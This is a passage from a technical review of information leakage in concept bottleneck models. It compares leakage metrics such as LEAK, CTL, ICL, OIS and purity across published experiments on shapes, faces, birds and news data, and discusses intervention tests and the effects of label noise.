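LEAK is then 0.40 / 1.00 = 0.4. Starting with the weakest concepts makes leaks easier to see, because their true values should do little to predict the answer. With this method, researchers also don't have to decide by hand which concepts are irrelevant to the task.

In a test on artificial data with 16 concepts, LEAK was 0.02 for random scores and 0.001 for noisy copies of the true values. It rose from 0.58 to 0.96 as the researchers made the scores follow the answer more closely. Scores that mixed the true concepts gave a LEAK of about 0.6 whether the mixing was slight or complete, so LEAK can detect mixing but not measure how severe it is.

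### Good answers from bad concepts

The next table gives three numbers for each model: the F1 of its answers, the quality of its concepts and LEAK.

| Source of labels | Shapes | Faces | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.99 / 0.99 / 0.18 | 0.95 / 0.75 / 0.41 | 0.69 / 0.91 / 0.10 |
| CLIP (LF-CBM) | 0.96 / 0.31 / 0.64 | 0.99 / 0.41 / 0.53 | 0.68 / 0.25 / 0.01 |
| CLIP (LaBo) | 0.76 / 0.31 / 0.81 | 0.97 / 0.38 / 0.42 | 0.27 / 0.25 / 0.01 |
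| Grounding DINO (VLG-CBM) | 0.52 / 0.24 / 0.06 | 0.98 / 0.32 / 0.92 | 0.60 / 0.79 / 0.02 |
| LLaVA | 0.54 / 0.17 / 0.14 | 0.95 / 0.51 / 0.99 | 0.66 / 0.43 / 0.02 |

Debole and colleagues call the middle numbers areas under the ROC curve, for which guessing gives 0.5. A value of 0.17 would then mean that a model usually ranks pictures without a concept above pictures with it, which is hard to believe as an average over 42 concepts. The numbers would make more sense as areas under a precision–recall curve, though this is only a conjecture. Guessing would then give roughly the share of pictures that contain the concept. In the shape scenes, every picture contains five of the 42 concepts, so that share averages about 0.12. Readers can still use the numbers to rank the models on a given collection, but not to tell how far a model is from guessing.

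On the shapes, LF-CBM detected red pills almost as well as the model with human labels, although its concepts were much worse. Its score for "green object" also varied with green and lime floors and walls, which would be expected if CLIP's similarity responds to green anywhere in the scene. No single concept clearly tracked the object's shape, yet the head could still identify a pill. Like random concepts, the 42 similarities give the head many different measurements of the picture, regardless of what the concepts are called.

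On faces, every model predicted gender well, but the models trained on machine labels all learned worse concepts than the one trained on human labels. The model trained on LLaVA's labels had the highest LEAK, 0.99, which fits the suspicion that LLaVA used the gender it had been given. However, the model trained on Grounding DINO's labels scored nearly as high.

The human-labelled model also leaked on faces, with a score of 0.41. Two concepts, "big lips" and "bald", seem to have contributed most. The researchers trained the extractor on the concept labels alone before they trained the head. This is therefore another case where the extractor leaked without being trained on the task, and better labels would not have prevented it.

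The concepts learned on birds may leak despite their low LEAK scores. LF-CBM named species about as well as the human-labelled model, with far worse concepts, but had a LEAK of only 0.01. LEAK measures only how much better a classifier does with predicted concepts than with true ones. The true bird attributes nearly determine the species, so once a classifier has enough of them, even very leaky predicted concepts can't do better. Debole and colleagues also warn that models with poor answers will show little or no leakage.

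The abstract's claim that concept accuracy and concept quality "are not strongly correlated" doesn't match the results. Across 75 trained models, concept accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.86 with disentanglement, a score for how far each learned concept predicts only one true concept. The evidence better supports the separate claim that good answers don't indicate good concepts.

### Has the gap closed?

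These results probably understate how well machines can now label. The labellers date from 2021 to 2024, and the researchers chose a small version of LLaVA to save computing time. They expect larger models might label better, but did not test this. The fixed vocabulary also put the machine-labelled models at a disadvantage in predicting the answer, because their designers intended them to use much longer lists of concepts.

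Even with newer benchmarks, there is no good evidence yet on whether the best current labellers match experts. In their tests from November 2026, Alshami and colleagues still describe human concept labels as costly, and they evaluate models without such labels separately. For these models they measure, among other things, whether the parts of different pictures that activate a concept look alike. This can show that a concept is consistent, but not that its name is correct.

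A stronger labeller would make fewer obvious mistakes, but its remaining mistakes may be consistent, which makes them harder to detect. High average accuracy would not make them harmless, as was the case with the language model that corrected robot concepts for Skirzyński and colleagues. Agreement with human labels is also not always the right goal, since species-level bird labels reward a labeller for reporting the colour of a bird's legs even when they are under water.

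Debole and colleagues suggest using the labeller's own confidence during training and asking people to label the concepts that the machine handles badly. Checking 50 photographs for each of the 112 bird concepts could identify those concepts with 5,600 judgements, less than half a per cent of the number that full labelling requires. The people who will use the explanations should do the checking, because an expert might accept "buff throat" without noticing that other people don't use the term.

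## Testing whether a concept has kept its meaning

Checking a sample of labels shows whether the labels are right, but not what a model trained on them has learned. Concept accuracy doesn't show this either, because it counts only which side of a threshold each score falls on. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, demonstrate the problem with three pairs of models, trained on generated data in which the true concepts determine the answer. The two models in a pair predict concepts and answers about equally well. They differ in the last column, which gives the accuracy of the answers after every concept has received its true value:

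| Data | Model | Concepts | Answers | Answers with true concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | Probabilities, λ = 5 | 99.3% | 99.0% | 100% |
| Numbers | Raw scores, λ = 5 | 99.5% | 99.1% | 70% |
| Sprites | Raw scores, λ = 5 | 99.3% | 96.5% | 100% |
| Sprites | Raw scores, λ = 0.5 | 99.2% | 96.5% | 86% |
| 3D shapes | Probabilities, λ = 0.1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 3D shapes | Probabilities, λ = 0.01 | 100% | 100% | 33% |

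λ is again the weight of the concept loss. The last model detects every concept correctly, but its head is right only a third of the time when it receives those same values as 0s and 1s. The head must have relied on finer differences between the scores.

### Measuring excess information

Parisini and colleagues compare how much a predicted concept Ĉ reveals about the answer Y with how much the true concept C reveals. Their concept-task leakage score is

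CTL = max(0, [I(Ĉ; Y) − I(C; Y)] / H(Y))

where I is mutual information and H(Y) is the entropy of the answer, meaning the uncertainty about it before anyone looks at a concept. The score lies between 0 and 1, and the researchers average it over all concepts.

In the earlier example of a concept c and an unrelated bit u, the answer was u, and the extractor gave the scores 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. The answer has an entropy of 1 bit. The score determines the answer and the true concept gives no information about it, so CTL = (1 − 0) / 1 = 1. Thresholding the score leaves only the value of c, so CTL falls to 0, while concept accuracy stays at 100%.

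The average CTL can be low even when one concept leaks badly. If one of 112 concepts has a CTL of 1 and the rest have 0, the average is 0.009. Parisini and colleagues found that leakage was often uneven across concepts, so the individual scores are worth reading, especially for a concept someone plans to correct.

CTL also misses information that only a combination of concepts reveals. Suppose the "fur" score is slightly high or slightly low at random, and the "tail" score varies with it for cats and in the opposite direction for dogs. Neither score alone distinguishes the animals, so both have a CTL of 0, but a flexible head that compares the scores can identify the animal every time. Because CTL is calculated by subtraction, a loss can also cancel a gain. A poor detector that loses 0.3 bits of what its concept reveals about the answer, and gains 0.3 bits about the answer from elsewhere,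 has a CTL of 0.

Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, avoid both problems by measuring what all the predicted concepts together add once the true ones are known:

I(Y; Ĉ | C) = H(Y | C) − H(Y | Ĉ, C)

This measure is 1 bit for both the example with u and the cats and dogs. But it is always 0 when the true concepts determine the answer, because nothing can then add information about it. All six models in the table above would score 0, including the three that fail when given the true values. (The LEAK score has a similar limitation on birds.) CTL can detect those failures because it compares each predicted concept with a single true concept, which usually doesn't determine the answer alone.

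### Measuring mixed concepts

A score can also absorb information about other labelled concepts. The interconcept leakage score of Parisini and colleagues measures this for each pair:

ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, I(Ĉᵢ; Ĉⱼ) / √(H(Ĉᵢ) H(Ĉⱼ)) − I(Cᵢ; Cⱼ) / √(H(Cᵢ) H(Cⱼ)))

The second term allows for real correlations, such as the one between yellow bellies and yellow breasts, which good detectors should reproduce. Suppose u in the first example is also a labelled concept with its own perfect detector. The four-valued score for c has an entropy of 2 bits and shares 1 bit of information with u, so ICL = 1/√2 − 0, or about 0.71.

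*Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* also uses the name ICL for a slightly different formula, which divides both terms by the entropies of the predicted scores. Suppose two true concepts have 1 bit of entropy each and share 0.5 bits, while two predicted scores have 2 bits each and share 1 bit. The original formula gives 1/2 − 0.5/1 = 0, and the later one gives (1 − 0.5)/2 = 0.25. ICL values from the two papers are therefore not comparable.

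The oracle impurity score (OIS) is an older measure that uses small neural networks. For each pair of concepts, a network tries to predict true concept j from the predicted score for concept i, and its AUROC goes into a table. A second table contains the results when the networks receive the true concepts instead. With k concepts,

OIS = (2/k) × √(sum of squared differences between the tables)

In the example with u, the score for c predicts u with an AUROC of 1, whereas the true c would give 0.5. The other entries don't differ, so OIS = (2/2) × √0.25 = 0.5.

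Parisini and colleagues found that the OIS was well above zero even for hard models with independently trained heads, and that it varied widely between repeated measurements of the same model. Squaring the differences may explain part of this, because errors in either direction then count as impurity. If the difference for every pair of distinct concepts were off by 0.05, up or down, a model with many concepts and no leakage would score about 0.1.

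The disentanglement score from DCI (disentanglement, completeness and informativeness), which Debole and colleagues used, measures whether each predicted concept helps to predict only one true concept. A tester trains a model to predict the true concepts from all the predicted ones and records how important each predicted concept is for each true one. A predicted concept's score is 1 minus the entropy of its importances, with the entropy scaled so that equal importances give a score of 0. With two true concepts, importances of 100% and 0% give a score of 1, while 90% and 10% give 0.53.

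A high DCI score doesn't rule out leakage of information about unlabelled properties, because the test has no labels for them. It also doesn't guarantee that the concept changes in a predictable direction. In the earlier table of disc sizes, concept B's values rise and fall erratically with size, but it could still get a perfect score if the tester's model is flexible enough.

CBM-Bench, the benchmark by Alshami and colleagues, adds a purity score. For each true concept, it measures the distance d to every predicted concept. This distance is the uncertainty left about the true concept when the predicted one is known, plus the uncertainty left about the predicted concept when the true one is known. CBM-Bench converts each distance into a match score, 1/(1 + d), and reports the gap between the best and second-best scores. Hard models had higher purity than soft ones on all three collections.

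Purity is hard to compare across datasets because it depends on how common the concepts are. Perfect detectors of independent concepts score 0.67 (with d in bits) when each concept is present in half of the pictures, but only 0.36 when each is present in 5%, because two mostly absent concepts are already close to each other. The comparison of hard and soft models may also be uneven, since any variation in a soft score beyond yes and no, even noise, adds to its distance.

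### Changing the concepts and watching the answer

Extra information in a score does no harm if the head ignores it. Correcting the concepts tests whether it does. Parisini and colleagues compare a model's accuracy after all its concepts have received their true values with that of a new head trained on true values from the start. The comparison allows for tasks that this type of head can't solve anyway. They then tested how well each leakage score predicted the shortfall, using at least 60 models on each of eight datasets:

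| Score | Correlation with the shortfall | Datasets with p < 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| CTL | 0.49 to 0.84 | 8 of 8 |
| ICL | 0.41 to 0.86 | 5 of 8 |
| OIS | −0.06 to 0.82 | 3 of 8 |

CTL is the best of the three, but its correlation of 0.49 on photographs of skin lesions accounts for only 24% of the variation. The models also differed mainly in λ and in whether they passed on probabilities or raw scores. A low λ increases leakage and makes corrections less effective, so part of the correlation may exist only because λ affects both.

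Poor results after corrections can have causes other than leakage, so the researchers go too far in treating them as certain evidence of it. In *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, the drop in a label-free model's accuracy is consistent with leakage. But on CIFAR-10, accuracy also dropped for hard models when nearly all 143 concepts had been set. Their heads receive only yes/no values, so fine differences between scores can't be the cause. The "true" values came from CLIP, and some may have been wrong.

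Skirzyński and colleagues use a better control. They replace each score with the model's own prediction, thresholded at 0.5, which keeps each concept marked as present or absent and removes only the finer detail. When CLIP had labelled the robot concepts, correcting every uncertain concept prediction reduced the accuracy of a label-free bottleneck from 72% to 54%. Thresholding the predictions without correcting them reduced accuracy by a similar amount. The model had therefore relied on detail in the scores, and the corrected values were not the main cause of the drop.

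A change near zero is harder to interpret. ECBM, one design in the same benchmark, predicts its first answer from an encoding of the image. With the right set of concepts, it was 87.3% accurate before any corrections, 85.0% after at most one, 85.4% after at most three and 91.0% after all uncertain concepts had been corrected. The average change is −0.2 points because the early losses and the later gain nearly cancel. Concept embedding models changed by at most 0.2 points on the machine-made concept sets, but only about 5% of the robots had any concept uncertain enough to correct, so the test made few corrections.

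The head also affects how much corrections help. The researchers required the weight on "has knees" to be zero or positive, as a designer might reasonably do, and training set it to zero. The model became more accurate before corrections, but correcting all uncertain concepts now added only 1 to 2 points instead of about 8. A small gain from corrections therefore does not by itself show that a concept has lost its meaning.

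A large gain from correcting a concept doesn't show that the concept has kept its meaning either. Training for concept embedding models often includes corrections, in which the concept's true value selects its "present" or "absent" vector. On two of five datasets, Parisini and colleagues found that the vector matching the true value contained more information about the answer than the other one. Correcting a concept can then improve the answer by selecting the more informative vector. They call this alignment leakage.

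Removing concepts can also expose such information. Alshami and colleagues set concepts to zero one at a time, starting with the most influential. Averaged over the whole process, an ordinary bottleneck model identified bird species correctly about 10% of the time, compared with 47% for a concept embedding model. The embedding model's vectors seem to contain so much information about the species that the remaining vectors can often make up for the removed ones.

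Retraining on shuffled labels tests whether the answers depend on what the labels mean, and the result varies with the kind of shuffle. Swapping the names "red" and "striped" throughout the data changes nothing, because the head learns the swapped roles. Shuffling the labels among individual pictures breaks the link between picture and label, so if the answers stay accurate, they must come from other information in the scores. With birds, one could also give each species another species' attribute list. Those labels would be false but would still identify the species, so accurate answers would show that the task doesn't require true descriptions. The earlier experiments with random phrases worked on the same principle. All these versions test a training method, so they can't show whether the concepts in one finished model have kept their meaning.

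### How the estimate affects the result

The simplest way to estimate mutual information from a list of scores is to sort the scores into bins and count how often each bin occurs with each answer. In the example with u, the more confident scores are 0.99, 0.97, 0.03 and 0.01. With bins of width 0.1, the two high scores share a bin and so do the two low ones, so CTL is 0, but with bins of width 0.01, CTL is 1.

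Narrow bins have the opposite problem when data are scarce, because chance differences between bins look like information. The usual approximation for this bias, in bits, is (bins − 1)(classes − 1) / (2N ln 2), where N is the number of examples. With 10 bins, 200 species and the 5,794 test photographs of birds, a score unrelated to the species would appear to contain about 0.22 bits about it, and an unrelated yes/no label about 0.02 bits. Dividing the difference by the entropy of the species, 7.6 bits, gives a CTL of about 0.03 even when there is no leakage.

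Parisini and colleagues estimate information from distances between neighbouring data points instead of using bins. The estimate has a bias that depends on the number of dimensions, so they can't subtract the result for a yes/no label from the result for a 16-dimensional concept vector. For concept embedding models, they therefore compare vectors only with other vectors. They found that models whose vectors contained more information about the answer predicted it more accurately, whatever their concept accuracy. Stronger concept supervision also increased each vector's information about other concepts, the reverse of its effect in ordinary bottlenecks.

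To estimate leakage, Makonnen and colleagues train two classifiers, one on the true concepts and one on the true and predicted concepts together, and subtract their average log losses. They tested the method on generated data with 30 levels of leakage and 500 to 10,000 examples. The estimates mostly fell as the true leakage fell, but their size depended on the type of classifier. Some were negative, although true leakage cannot be. This can happen when the second classifier has more inputs than it can learn to use from the available examples. Boosted decision trees gave the most reliable estimates. Such estimates are more useful for comparing models under one fixed procedure than for measuring the absolute amount of leakage.

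### What the tests have found

Parisini and colleagues used the CTL and ICL scores together to study four causes of leakage. They count one kind of model as leakier than another if one score is clearly higher and the other isn't clearly lower.

- **Weak concept supervision:** raising λ reduced leakage, but not to zero. Above a λ of about 10, some models learned the task badly or leaked more again.
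- **Too much room in the scores:** raw scores leaked more than probabilities, even at the best λ.
- **Missing concepts:** removing concepts increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons.
- **A head that is too simple:** leakage increased in 7 of 9 comparisons when a linear head had to learn a non-linear rule.

The part of the rule that a linear head can't express tends to end up in the concept scores, much as it ends up in a side channel when the model has one.

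*Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* addresses two of these causes. Its model, f-CBM, penalizes leakage using an estimate of CTL, and its more flexible head learns a curve for each concept instead of a single weight. The table compares f-CBM with three other methods on news texts (with the smaller of two CLIP networks) and on 15 bird species (with the larger). CT-CBM selects concepts that are easy to detect and uses a side channel only during training. Concept error is the root-mean-square error.

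| Method | News: answers | News: concept error | News: CTL | Birds: answers | Birds: concept error | Birds: CTL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 86.6% | 0.043 | 0.028 | 72.3% | 0.081 | 0.025 |
| Label-free | 91.0% | 1.264 | 0.212 | 76.7% | 1.528 | 0.086 |
| CT-CBM | 91.0% | 0.101 | 0.244 | 77.8% | 0.201 | 0.065 |
| f-CBM | 90.6% | 0.056 | 0.005 | 85.3% | 0.273 | 0.045 |

On the news task, f-CBM has by far the lowest leakage and nearly the most accurate answers. The abstract's claim of the best overall trade-off is less convincing on the bird task with the larger network, where independent training gave lower leakage and better concept predictions, though much less accurate answers. The bird task is also unusual because the models received text descriptions generated from each bird's annotated attributes, so the input came close to stating the concepts. The label-free model's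 concept errors are large partly because its training loss rewards the right pattern of scores, regardless of their size.

Low CTL is weak evidence that concepts have kept their meaning if the model was trained to reduce CTL, because the information could have moved into combinations of concepts. Correcting concepts is a more independent test. On a collection of news articles with pictures, f-CBM was the only model whose answers kept improving as the researchers corrected more concepts. The independently trained model improved at first and then declined slightly, although its CTL was only 0.027. The same method's CTL of 0.922 on the news texts with the larger network looks wrong, because its CTL is at most 0.042 on the other collections, where its concept errors are similarly small.

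In CBM-Bench, hard models had almost no leakage on any of the three collections. Soft models leaked more, especially on PartImageNet and Pascal-Part, where many classes share the same few parts. Alshami and colleagues combine three measures into a single "intervention risk":

risk = CTL + (1 − grounding) + (1 − purity)

Grounding is the share of a concept's saliency map that falls on the annotated part. The hard models had lower risk even on PartImageNet, where they usually gave the wrong answer, so a model can have low risk and still be useless for its task. The risk formula also adds its terms together, which assumes that one unit of each does equal harm, and the researchers call it a heuristic.

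The grounding term depends heavily on the saliency method. On birds, it ranged from 26% to 40% across the six models with one method and from 53% to 68% with another. The methods also ranked the models differently, with an average correlation between rankings of 0.16 on birds and 0.10 on Pascal-Part, so changing the method could change which model appears safer to correct.

Even concept accuracy can vary widely between evaluations. The minimal bottleneck of Almudévar and colleagues had a concept accuracy of about 96% on birds in its designers' tests but 72% in CBM-Bench, where always answering "absent" would have scored higher. It still had the best species accuracy in that benchmark. The gap may be due more to different settings or a badly placed threshold than to worse concepts.

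### When the labels themselves are the problem

All of the leakage and purity scores treat the annotations as correct. If the annotations are noisy, a good detector can appear to leak. Suppose an answer depends only on whether a knee has a bone spur, half of the knees have one, and 20% of the annotations are wrong at random. The annotations then carry 0.28 bits of information about the answer, while a perfect detector's output carries 1 bit. The detector's CTL is 0.72, although it responds only to the spur.

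Labels can also hide leakage. In the news experiments, the concept values treated as true were similarity scores from CLIP and a language model. If those scores contain information about the topic beyond the named concepts, I(C; Y) rises and CTL falls. A model that reproduces the contaminated labels exactly will have a CTL of 0.

With the usual bird labels, an extractor that only recognises the species could pass all of these tests. Its CTL and ICL would be 0, and its purity would be as high as the data allow. Correcting its concepts would change nothing, because they would already agree with the labels.

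The hard models in CBM-Bench come close to this. Despite their good scores, they usually missed the new attribute on synthetic birds with one attribute replaced, and still predicted the old one in about half of the pictures. These pictures expose the fault because their labels describe what is visible and no longer follow from the species. New labels for real photographs of unusual birds could also expose it, provided the annotators see only the relevant part of each picture and don't know the species.
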